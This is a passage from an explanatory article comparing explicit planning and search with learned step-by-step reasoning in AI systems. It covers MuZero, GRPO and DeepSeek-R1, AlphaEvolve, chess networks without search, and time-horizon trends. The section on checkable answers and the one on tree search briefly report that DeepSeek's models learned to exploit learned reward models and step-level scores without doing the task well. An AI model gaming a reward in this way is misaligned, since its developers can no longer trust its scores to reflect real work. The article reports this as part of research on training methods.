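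LeCun has since left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which launched in January 2026. IBM reports that the company raised $1.03 billion, and its investor Serena's *AMI Labs* page describes the aim as world models that can plan sequences of actions under real-world constraints. Public evidence is still limited. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, researchers connected with AMI reported in October 2026 that their planner improved a robot arm's success rate, but they used a benchmark specific to their laboratory. In another paper, they reported that a JEPA model with 109 million parameters beat a much larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, on a custom measure of how well its representations matched those of other models, which provides little evidence about planning. FutureSearch adds that AMI has produced theory and research papers but has not yet released the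 trained models, and that LeCun hopes for industrial use in 2027.

### Whether tree search fits into a transformer

AlphaZero and V-JEPA 2 both run a search procedure that engineers wrote. In a 2020 post, Byrnes gave a reason to doubt that a large enough network would learn to search without one. Neural networks do many simple calculations in parallel. He suggested that a generic recurrent network, which feeds its own output back in, could carry out MCTS only by using these calculations to imitate an ordinary step-by-step computer and then running the search on that imitation, even though the search could have run in parallel from the start. Byrnes guessed that this might be a million times less efficient than a program written for the purpose. If AGI needs a computation like MCTS, developers will have to add it to the network as a separate part, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero.

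Byrnes stated the argument with very low confidence, and corrected it after a discussion with the writer Gwern and others. He had claimed that neural-network calculations in general were a bad fit for some tasks, but he came to see "neural-network calculations" as too vague a category. One counterexample was TreeQN, which Schrittwieser and colleagues describe as a network with the structure of a search tree. His corrected claim is that any *particular* architecture, such as a GPT-style transformer, will be extremely inefficient at some kinds of information processing. This is easier to defend, but it no longer shows that AGI needs a separate search program, because developers could change the architecture and AGI might not require tree search.

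The post also describes an alternative based on the brain. Byrnes suggested that the neocortex contains many small models, each of which predicts sensory inputs or the activity of other models. Models that contradict each other compete until a consistent set remains, and nearly the same process can produce plans. He thought that a transformer might learn to imitate this process, but that it would need many examples to add a new concept to its weights and its imitation might fail in unusual cases. Its fixed number of layers would also limit how long it could search, as if a person could use only the first 100 milliseconds of thought.

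Later systems have weakened the last objection, since reasoning models can continue a line of thought in text and models with tools can run a search in ordinary code. Neither method lets a model permanently learn a new concept from a few examples. In 2023, Byrnes added a note to the post telling readers not to assume he still agreed with most of it.

### Long plans and continuous actions

Assran and colleagues say long plans are difficult for their system because prediction errors build up, as a commenter on Millidge's post also argued, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with length. If a robot considered only 10 movements at each step, an 18-step task would allow $10^{18}$ sequences. In their speed test, they avoided both problems by planning one movement ahead. They also had to try several camera positions by hand, because the model infers directions from the image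 and can get them wrong when the robot's base is out of view.

Replanning after every movement helps keep the errors small, and so do other methods. Assran and colleagues trained their model partly on its own predictions so that it learned to continue from imperfect inputs. MuZero keeps its plans short and, as in Dreamer 4's training, uses a value function to estimate what follows the last imagined step. V-JEPA 2 has no value function and relies only on the distance between the predicted scene and the goal picture. That distance can mislead the robot when it has to do something else first, such as fetch an object, which is why the intermediate pictures mattered. The learned critic in LeCun's design would fill this gap. But a critic is a form of amortized computation, so a planner that relies on one for everything beyond the next few steps replaces much of its explicit planning with a learned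 function.

Continuous actions seem less of an obstacle than they once did. The cross-entropy method handled the robot arm, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists later algorithms related to MuZero for complex action spaces and for environments with random events. The drawback of the cross-entropy method is that it evaluated 8,000 candidates per movement. To reduce this computation, Assran and colleagues suggest following the gradient of the energy function or training a policy inside the world model to supply a good first guess. Adding such a policy would make their system a hybrid like AlphaZero.

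### Planning to learn and planning to act

MuZero uses search to calculate the policy's training targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested how much each use contributes. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and controlling simulated bodies. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100.

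A version whose only search was a one-step lookahead to calculate its targets reached a median score of 46.7. Deeper search for the targets raised this to 68.5. Using search only to choose actions during training raised it almost as much, to 66.7, because better actions gave the network more useful experience to learn from. Using both raised it to 90.3. Search after training added the remaining 9.7 points. It helped a lot in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright, but little in most of the other tasks.

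These results fit the Atari findings of Schrittwieser and colleagues. They also count against the view that planning helps mainly at the time of use, because most of its benefit had already passed into the policy. The planning didn't need to be deep either, since searches that looked only two steps ahead produced reasonable policies even in Go and Sokoban.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested the main argument for planning, that it helps in unfamiliar situations. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman, and then moved them to mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, then made it sharply worse. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But even with the perfect simulator, agents levelled off far below the performance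 they would have reached by training directly on the new mazes.

The reason seems to be that a planner needs good guidance from its learned policy and value function. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a search that examined every move equally, performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. The value function was unreliable for moves the policy rarely made, and the new search kept choosing moves whose values were overestimated. A good world model therefore isn't enough if the policy and value function fail in new situations. Hamrick and colleagues also ask whether an agent still needs the model if its policy and value function do generalize.

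Supporters of planning can point out that Hamrick and colleagues suspect many popular test environments don't demand much reasoning, and that they studied only single tasks that were mostly predictable and fully visible. Go and Acrobot, where search after training mattered most, may better represent the difficult parts of general work. Supporters could add that an agent that keeps learning on the job never leaves its training phase. It would keep using search to improve its policy, so the 43.6 points that planning added during training would still be a reason to use planning.

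The strongest reply is that agents trained on at most 100 small mazes had little chance to learn a value function that works elsewhere. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, and its planner did work in new laboratories. That answers the first half of Hamrick and colleagues' dilemma but not the second, because a policy built on the same video training might have worked there too. A fair test would give a planner and a policy the same pretrained network and robot data, then compare them on unfamiliar tasks.

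## The case for learned step-by-step reasoning

Besides planners and policies, there is a third kind of system, which computes for a long time before it acts but follows no search algorithm written by people. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop o1, the company's first reasoning model, argues for this design. He thinks a general system needs heavy computation at run time, and that the network should learn how to allocate it.

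### Why Brown moved away from programmed search

Brown himself spent years on programmed search. In the 2026 lecture *RL for LLMs*, he recalls that his group at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four poker professionals in 2015 and lost the 80,000-hand match. At the time, developers improved poker programs mainly by scaling up their models. His next program, Libratus, also planned during each hand and beat the professionals in 2017.

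But the search that worked in poker doesn't work for most other problems. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview from June 2025, Brown explains that a player in Texas hold'em can have only 1,326 pairs of hidden cards, so a program can consider them all. Stratego, a board game with 40 hidden pieces, has close to 40 factorial arrangements, which is too many for the poker methods. Brown would rather improve a model's general reasoning until it can also play such games.

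Before o1, developers wrote elaborate programs, known as scaffolds or harnesses, that called an ordinary language model many times to get something like reasoning. Brown says that reasoning models made much of this work unnecessary, and that scaffolds now often make their results worse. "The ideal harness is no harness," he told Latent Space. Unlike LeCun, he thinks large language models already have a world model, which improves with scale, so developers don't need to build one separately.

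Brown doesn't claim that thinking can replace what a network learned in training. He says a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it, and he expects that reasoning training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Reasoning also helps little with some questions, such as a person's date of birth, which a model without web access must either recall from training or guess.

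In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, a conversation from May 2026, Brown goes further in defending pretraining. After AlphaZero, many researchers tried to do without human data. This worked in chess and Go but not very well in StarCraft, which Brown says is because StarCraft has many more possible actions. Pretraining on internet text gave language models a starting point that made trial and error practical. Brown therefore agrees with Millidge that a learned function supplies most of the knowledge, but he doesn't expect that using it will take little computation.

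### Training on answers that a program can check

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the training that lets them go beyond imitating human text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the process in detail. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of $G$ solutions to one problem and raises the probability of those that did better than the rest. Each solution $i$ gets an advantage

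$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that solution and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dreamer 4 compared each outcome with the estimate of a value function. GRPO compares it with the other attempts at the same problem, so it needs no value function.

Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and only the second attempt is correct, which gives rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three attempts had been correct, each would have received 0.58 and the one failure −1.73. Rare successes on hard problems and rare mistakes on easy ones therefore have a large effect. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that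 problem.

Training then adjusts the weights to maximize the average over the group of

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta K_i.$$

$\rho_i$ is the solution's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function limits how much one update can gain from changing that probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for instance, the correct solution's term stops growing once the solution is 1.2 times as probable as before. $K_i$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

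Training assigns one advantage to the whole solution, so it also reinforces any detours and errors in a correct attempt. Liu points out in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on Brown's lecture, that the useful behaviour may be spread over many tokens while the reward depends only on the last few. Training over many attempts still reinforces helpful habits, such as checking a calculation, because they appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

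### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its longer answers

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying this method to a pretrained model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The prompt required only a reasoning process followed by an answer, each between its own tags. Half of the reward was for a correct result, which a program checked by comparing numbers or running code, and half was for following the format. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

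The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers became steadily longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. It increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.

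The model's developers contributed to the growth in its thinking time, although DeepSeek describes that growth as the model's own adaptation. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. This suggests that the shorter limit had been holding the model back, which a simple correlation between length and accuracy couldn't have shown.

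How much the model learned that was new is less clear. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives a modest interpretation, saying that training can move the correct answer to first place if it is already among the base model's 15 most probable guesses. The base model may also have learned from other companies' models, since DeepSeek acknowledges that its training data could have included their outputs. The mathematics of GRPO fits Kambhampati's account, because a solution that never appears among the samples can't earn a reward. But training also changes which solutions the model samples. Once the model picks up a habit such as checking its work, it can reach solutions that the original model would almost never have produced in full.

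DeepSeek also found that a smaller model can acquire these habits by imitation. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions from the finished R1, without any reinforcement learning, and the model scored 72.6 percent on AIME. A model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored 47 percent. The ability to reason step by step is therefore amortized in one sense, because training stores in the weights how to choose the next step, but the model still has to work through the steps each time it is used.

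The method depends on reliable checks. Brown disputes the common belief that it can work only in mathematics and programming. He cites Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes research reports, as proof that reasoning models can do well where no program can score the result. He argues that developers can improve a model as long as people can tell a good report from a poor one. DeepSeek's experience suggests that judging such work is harder than checking a numerical answer. It didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, its models learned to get high scores without doing the task well. It did use them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, since longer use risked the same problem.

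### Longer thinking and parallel attempts

Thinking time has grown quickly since the first reasoning models. In the lecture, Brown says that o1 thought for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematics olympiad for hours. Scaffolded systems now run for days or weeks. In a June 2026 podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, he says that GPT-5.5's performance on some benchmarks can keep improving for weeks before it levels off.

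Other evaluators also find that the amount of computation matters greatly. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran frontier models with large computation budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, and concluded that fixed-budget tests can underestimate the models' abilities. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, still usually compares models at a fixed level of spending, but agrees that this becomes less useful when scores keep rising at high levels of spending. Snell (2026) argues in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* that performance on the hardest reasoning tasks improves too slowly with pretraining alone.

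These findings support Brown's view of computation at the time of use, but they are weaker evidence that the network should control it, because the longest runs depend on scaffolds. In 2025, Brown called scaffolds, or harnesses, a crutch, objecting to those that make up for a model's weaknesses. A year later, he was describing results that needed scaffolds. For example, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Brown says that the public GPT-5.5 can also do so with enough scaffolding and computation. In his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he lists scaffolds and multi-agent methods alongside longer chains of thought as ways to raise performance. Whether the scaffolds behind week-long runs are also temporary will only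 become clear with later models.

Running several copies of a model is partly a way to save time. The steps in a chain of thought run one after another, so a very long chain takes a very long time. Parallel attempts finish sooner, but Brown considers them a less efficient use of computation because no attempt can build on another.

The simplest way to combine parallel attempts is to take the most common answer. With 16 attempts per problem, this raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9 to 86.7 percent. In Brown's lecture, the same method raises the score of Minerva, a Google model from 2022, from 33.6 to 50.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems, but it stops helping before 100 samples. Voting fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If 40 percent of attempts are right and 45 percent give the same wrong number, a larger sample makes the wrong number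 more likely to win.

A reliable checker removes this limit. If one attempt in ten is correct, 16 independent attempts have an 81 percent chance of including at least one correct answer, and the checker will identify it. Without a reliable checker, another model can serve as judge. Brown told No Priors that running a model five times and letting a judge choose the best response can raise benchmark scores considerably. He warns that this makes a system look better than it is unless the comparison accounts for the extra computation.

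He also wants agents to do more than make separate attempts at the same task. Human civilization advanced because people specialized and passed on what they knew, and he expects large numbers of AI agents to do the same. Coordinating many copies of a model doesn't require programmed search, because the model can learn when to bring in other agents and what to ask them.

### When it helps to keep failed attempts in view

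A long chain of thought often contains several attempts, and the model can see the earlier failures when it starts again. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, analyse when this is better than making independent attempts. They treat a solution as a path of $n$ steps with up to $W$ choices at each step. After a failure, the model points to a step that it thinks was wrong, and that step becomes less likely in later attempts:

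$$\ell(a \mid h) = \ell_0(a \mid h) - \eta\, m(h,a)$$

In this formula, $\ell_0$ is the original score for taking step $a$ after the partial solution $h$, and $m(h,a)$ counts how often the model has flagged that step. Each flag multiplies the step's odds by $e^{-\eta}$. In a simplified version of the problem, Wolf and colleagues derive the best value of $\eta$ from how reliable the flags are. If 80 percent of them are correct, $\eta$ is $\ln 4$, so each flag divides the odds by 4.

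The most important factor is how early in the path the model can locate its mistake. Suppose a problem has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong choice. A model that guesses afresh each time succeeds about once in a million attempts. But if every failure reveals the *first* wrong step, and the model never takes that step again, it needs at most 20 failures before it succeeds, because each failure rules out every path that begins with the same mistake.

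Now suppose the model can find mistakes only in the second half of its solution. After a wrong first step, it will eliminate one ending after another without revising the beginning. Wolf and colleagues prove that its chance of a correct first step then doesn't improve for at least $2^{n/2}$ attempts, which is 1,024 in this example. Looking back at past failures therefore gives no real advantage over starting afresh. They also show that if the model marks a wrong step as promising, it becomes less likely to find the solution.

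The favourable result also requires that the base model give the correct next step at least a small probability and that it not return to a path it has already rejected. Real models often do return to rejected paths, and Wolf and colleagues found that these loops account for many of the failures they examined. They also tested a small model on arithmetic and equations with one planted error, and it often found the exact step. When another small model worked on AIME problems, most of its self-corrections changed its chance of success only slightly, but a few increased it greatly. These tests are too small to show how well frontier models locate early mistakes in long, open-ended work.

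Training can improve this skill. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), models explored while an exact checker labelled the dead ends, and were then trained to return to the last step from which a solution was still possible. In one task, the model had to find a path through a network, given only the exits from its current position. Its success rate was 72.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on successful paths. The gains were 14 to 27 points in four versions of a small sudoku task, and 13 points in a block-stacking task. The researchers designed the path-finding task to require backtracking, so its larger gain is a poor guide to the benefit elsewhere. The system is also partly programmed, because when the model signals that it should go back, ordinary code removes the failed steps and inserts a short note about them.

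### Tree search around language models

Before reasoning models, researchers tried to supply the missing search with an external program. The best-known example is Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. Their program prompted GPT-4 to propose several next steps and then to judge how promising each one was, kept the best few, and repeated the process. They tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4 percent of the puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought and 74 percent with the tree search, which kept five candidates at each step.

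The puzzle suits this method unusually well because it has only three steps and a bad intermediate result is often easy to recognize. DeepSeek struggled to use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) for general reasoning. It split answers into parts, used a value model to guide the search, and trained both the language model and the value model on the solutions it found, much as AlphaZero does. But text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position, and when DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The value model was also hard to train, and its errors weakened the whole search because it guided every step. DeepSeek reported that MCTS could still improve answers at inference time, but that it couldn't get repeated search and training to keep improving the model.

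It also gave up on reward models that score each step of a solution. Outside narrow tasks, steps are hard to define, and it is harder still to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, people couldn't label steps at the necessary scale, and the language model learned to exploit the scores. The step-level models helped rank finished answers, but not enough to justify the added computation.

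DeepSeek said its failures don't prove that these methods can't work. But the failures do show why AlphaZero's approach was hard to transfer. It relies on a good value function, while learned reasoning needs only a check at the end.

### Two contests between search and learned reasoning

In 2024, Google DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two systems. AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both attempted that year's problems with reasoning models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

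| System | Time | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | 28 | Search for formal proofs, after people had translated the problems |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | Within the contest limit | 35 | Natural-language reasoning with parallel lines of thought |
| OpenAI's experimental model (2025) | Within the contest limit | 35 | Natural-language reasoning without tools |

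The newer systems solved five problems instead of four, in less time and without a translator. This is a success for Brown's side, since a general method overtook one designed for formal proofs. But the systems were tested a year apart on different problems, and Google's entry explored several solutions in parallel. Formal search also improved. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that uses a relative of MCTS to find Lean proofs, also solved five of the 2025 problems. Lean proofs can be checked without a human grader, which matters more as proofs get longer.

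ARC-AGI-2 shows a similar pattern over a shorter period. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In January 2026, a system that Johan Land built around GPT-5.2 scored 72.9 percent by combining many different attempts at each puzzle. In February, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent without a purpose-built program around it, at a small fraction of the cost. An updated Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent.

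Land's lead lasted about a month, as Brown's view of scaffolds would predict. But his system showed what January's models could do with more computation than their developers had given them, and the next generation of models reached that level by default. Outer search can remain useful at the frontier even if each scaffold soon becomes obsolete.

### Where a program can check the candidates

The case for outer search is strongest in problems where a program can score candidate solutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, is the clearest example. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns a score. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of the programs it has tried. In each round, it puts some of these programs and their scores into a prompt, Gemini models propose changes to the code, and the evaluator runs the new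 version. Promising results are added to the database. When AlphaEvolve selects programs for the prompt, it favours high scores but preserves some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

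Google DeepMind also tested the system with parts removed. Removing the evolutionary loop made results worse, and so did using only a small language model in place of the usual combination of models. Better proposals and a better search each helped, so the learned and programmed parts weren't substitutes for each other. A single chain of thought would struggle to do the same job, because the loop can run for thousands of rounds and scores each candidate by running it rather than relying on the model's assessment.

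AlphaEvolve's language model never learns from the search, because only the prompts change. TTT-Discover, a January 2026 system from Stanford, Nvidia and other institutions, instead continues to train its model by reinforcement learning while it works on one problem. It aims for a single excellent solution rather than good average performance. Using an openly available model, it improved slightly on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers, and it also wrote faster code for graphics processors. AlphaProof had also trained during use at the olympiad, on variations of the contest problems. Both systems store the results of their search in the network's weights during use, so we can no longer distinguish amortized computation from planning by whether it happens in training or in use.

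All these systems need an evaluator that is quick to run and hard to exploit, and few everyday tasks have one. Brown's position is compatible with using one where it exists. He told Latent Space that a model playing a game should be able to call a tool that checks whether a move is legal, as long as the model chooses when to use it. A reasoning model could call AlphaEvolve's evaluator in the same way, but it would have to learn which candidates to keep, which to combine and when to start again. AlphaEvolve's developers wrote the rules for those decisions into the program.

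## How much a network can do in a single pass

Reasoning models, tree searches and AlphaEvolve's loop all run a trained network many times. The better the network's answer from a single pass, the less these methods can add. Chess gives the clearest measurement because the same network can play with and without search, and the difference in ratings shows how much strength the search adds.

### Chess without a tree search

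Ruoss and colleagues built a dataset called ChessBench from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For each distinct position in these games, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion move values. The largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, learned to predict which of 128 equal brackets each value fell into.

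Memorization explains little of what the network can do, since almost every chess game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data. The network solved 95.4 percent of the 10,000 puzzles in the main test, matching every move of the solution, although only 1.33 percent of the puzzles began from a position in the training set.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games. Leela in the table is Leela Chess Zero, which, like AlphaZero, learned from self-play.

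| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, policy network alone | One pass, then the most probable move | 2292 | 88.6 |
| ChessBench transformer | Scores every legal move | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, value network alone | Scores the position after every legal move | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Search (the transformer's teacher) | 2711 | 99.8 |
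| Leela, 400 simulations | Monte Carlo tree search | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per board | Search | 2935 | 100.0 |

The Leela rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same network. Search adds 440 points to the value network, and a player with that advantage scores about 93 percent against the weaker player. The transformer was rated 412 points below its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close this gap or whether closing it requires a different design.

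The transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, after 174 games against people, but its rating against other programs was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on and benefit when the network fails to win from a winning position. Most people on the site rarely play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. The network also sometimes makes tactical blunders, which programs are more likely than people to punish.

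Strong players who reviewed its games supported the last explanation. They found that the network plays aggressively and often gives up pieces for a long-term advantage, which works well against people. When it lost to programs, it was usually because of a single blunder. In one game, its bishop captured a pawn on h3, and a simple pawn move then trapped the bishop.

The network also had some help from Stockfish. When the network's top five moves all appeared to have a winning chance above 99 percent, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and then played the one Stockfish rated highest. This made winning positions easier to convert, but it can't explain how the network reached them.

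Ruoss and colleagues describe a rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, say "master" rather than "grandmaster". They note that online ratings run well above ratings from face-to-face play, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls that would settle the question. The only other recorded games they could find were from a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.

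### Scoring every move is a one-move lookup

The ChessBench program chooses a move by running its transformer once for each legal move, typically about 30 passes rather than one, and comparing the scores. This is the smallest form of explicit planning. Miłosz and colleagues call it a "one-ply value lookup", where a ply is one player's move. Leela's value network works in much the same way.

Leela's policy network uses only one pass, and its rating is 126 points lower than the value network's. The difference between AlphaZero's two outputs is 215 points. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks on 40 million examples each, and the network that scored moves finished 252 points above the one that named Stockfish's preferred move. The lookup may not explain all of this gap. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of it arises because the name of the best move contains no information about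 how good the alternatives were.

Millidge's worry about unfamiliar situations also applies to chess. In Fischer random chess, the pieces on each side's back row start in a shuffled order. The smallest ChessBench network, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random. The rules for moving the pieces are the same, so a search program would need little adjustment. Ruoss and colleagues didn't report this test for their largest network, which might have done better.

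### Training a network to play without search

Miłosz and colleagues started from a stronger network that uses one pass per move. This 15-layer transformer from the Leela project, rated about 2374, had been trained to predict how often a tree search visited each move. They saw two problems with this training. The most visited move isn't always the best one for a player that can't search afterwards. The training games also came from players that did search, so their positions differ from those a network reaches on its own.

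Their remedy was to let the network play against itself without any search. After each move $a$, which leads from position $s$ to position $s'$, training compares the player's prospects before and after:

$$A(s,a) = \left[1 - v(s')\right] - v(s)$$

Here $v$ is the expected score of the side to move, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Suppose $v$ is 0.60 before a player's move and 0.35 after it, when it is the opponent's turn. The player's expected score is now $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$, so the move gets an advantage of 0.05 and becomes more probable.

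With this signal alone, the network collapsed onto a single opening line, which it played 99.9 percent of the time. Moves it no longer tried couldn't earn a reward, the same difficulty that GRPO has with solutions a language model never writes. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising:

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

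Here $\pi_0(a)$ is the original network's probability for a move and $\pi(a)$ is the new network's. A move whose probability falls from 30 percent to 15 percent adds 0.21 to the sum, and one whose probability falls from 30 percent to 0.3 percent adds 1.38.

After 2,000 training steps, one version with this penalty solved 94.9 percent of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9, and 81 percent of forced mates in four moves, up from 77. In playing strength, the highest-rated version gained only 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3, and some of that was probably luck because it was the best of many versions. Training mostly promoted moves that the network had already ranked second or third. It corrected none of the 390 wrong decisions where the original network had given the right move less than a 5 percent chance.

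The clearest gap between puzzle skill and playing strength appeared in a comparison network that Miłosz and colleagues trained directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8 percent of the test puzzles, more than any of the self-play versions, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it scored about 22 percent in 1,000 games against the original network. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the drop to training on positions from a fixed collection instead of the network's own games. A puzzle always contains a winning idea, while most positions in a real game don't, so the network may have learned to favor tactical moves even where no tactic works.

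The drop shows that a network can get better at isolated problems while getting worse at tasks made up of many connected decisions. Tests of single answers can therefore be misleading, because most of the work an AGI would have to do involves such tasks.

The original network's results also got worse as the solution got longer. It found 99.9 percent of mates in one, 98.8 percent of mates in two, 92.6 percent in three, 77.2 percent in four and 58.0 percent in five. Having more moves to get right explains very little of the decline, since the network would solve 99.7 percent of mates in five if every move were as easy as a mate in one. The early moves are harder because their benefit appears only several moves later, and search helps most with moves of this kind.

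### Language models that must answer at once

*Think Fast* (2026) measures how well general-purpose language models perform without a chain of thought, meaning without writing out intermediate steps. It combines results from 43 benchmarks into a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a 50 percent horizon of about 3 minutes, so it gets about half of the tasks right that take a skilled person 3 minutes.

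This horizon has been doubling about every 373 days, with a 95 percent interval of 167 to 691 days. At the central rate, it would take about seven and a half years to grow from 3 minutes to an eight-hour working day, but the interval allows for anything from a little over three years to almost fourteen. We therefore can't tell from the trend whether models will handle day-long tasks without written reasoning within the next ten years.

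Models allowed to reason and use tools have far longer horizons. METR put the 50 percent horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, although a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months.

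The 320-fold gap between 16 hours and 3 minutes doesn't measure how much reasoning adds, because the two figures come from different kinds of task. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the model can run a program, read the error message and try again. A benchmark for immediate answers has to use questions that a model can answer without running code or retrying.

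The human times also measure different things. A person who spends three minutes on a mathematics problem spends most of that time thinking. An hour of programming includes reading files, typing and waiting for tests to finish, and a model can do much of this quickly without deep reasoning. Tools also supply information that thinking alone could not, such as whether code runs. The gap between the two horizons therefore combines the effects of written reasoning, tools, feedback and different tasks.

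The difference in growth is a little more informative, because each trend compares models on one kind of test. METR's horizon has grown several times faster than the central estimate for immediate answers, which suggests that much of the recent progress on long tasks came from what models do over many steps. But the two trends may cover different models and periods, and some tasks could be easier to improve on than others.

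### Why the number of layers matters

A transformer processes its input in a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but it needs the previous layer's output before it can start. A network of any size therefore can't solve a problem in one pass if the problem needs more consecutive steps than the network's layers can carry out.

Suppose five people stand in a line in the order ABCDE and follow a list of instructions. After "swap the first two", the line is BACDE. After "move the last person to the front", it is EBACD, and after "reverse the last three", it is EBDCA. Each instruction is a permutation, a rearrangement of the five places, and the task is to work out the final order after a long list of them.

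A network can save some steps by combining instructions in pairs. While one part works out the joint effect of the first two, another does the same for the third and fourth. Later layers combine those results in pairs again, until one result is left. A list of 1,024 instructions takes 10 such rounds, and each doubling of the list adds another, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can do.

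Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem for lists of every length. With a chain of thought, the model can solve it by writing down the line after each instruction, so the next pass only has to apply one more instruction to what it has just written. The text carries the last layer's result back to the first layer, and the model can use all its layers again for the next instruction. More generally, they show that $T$ written steps are enough to reproduce any logical circuit with $T$ gates, because each step can work out one gate's value and write it down.

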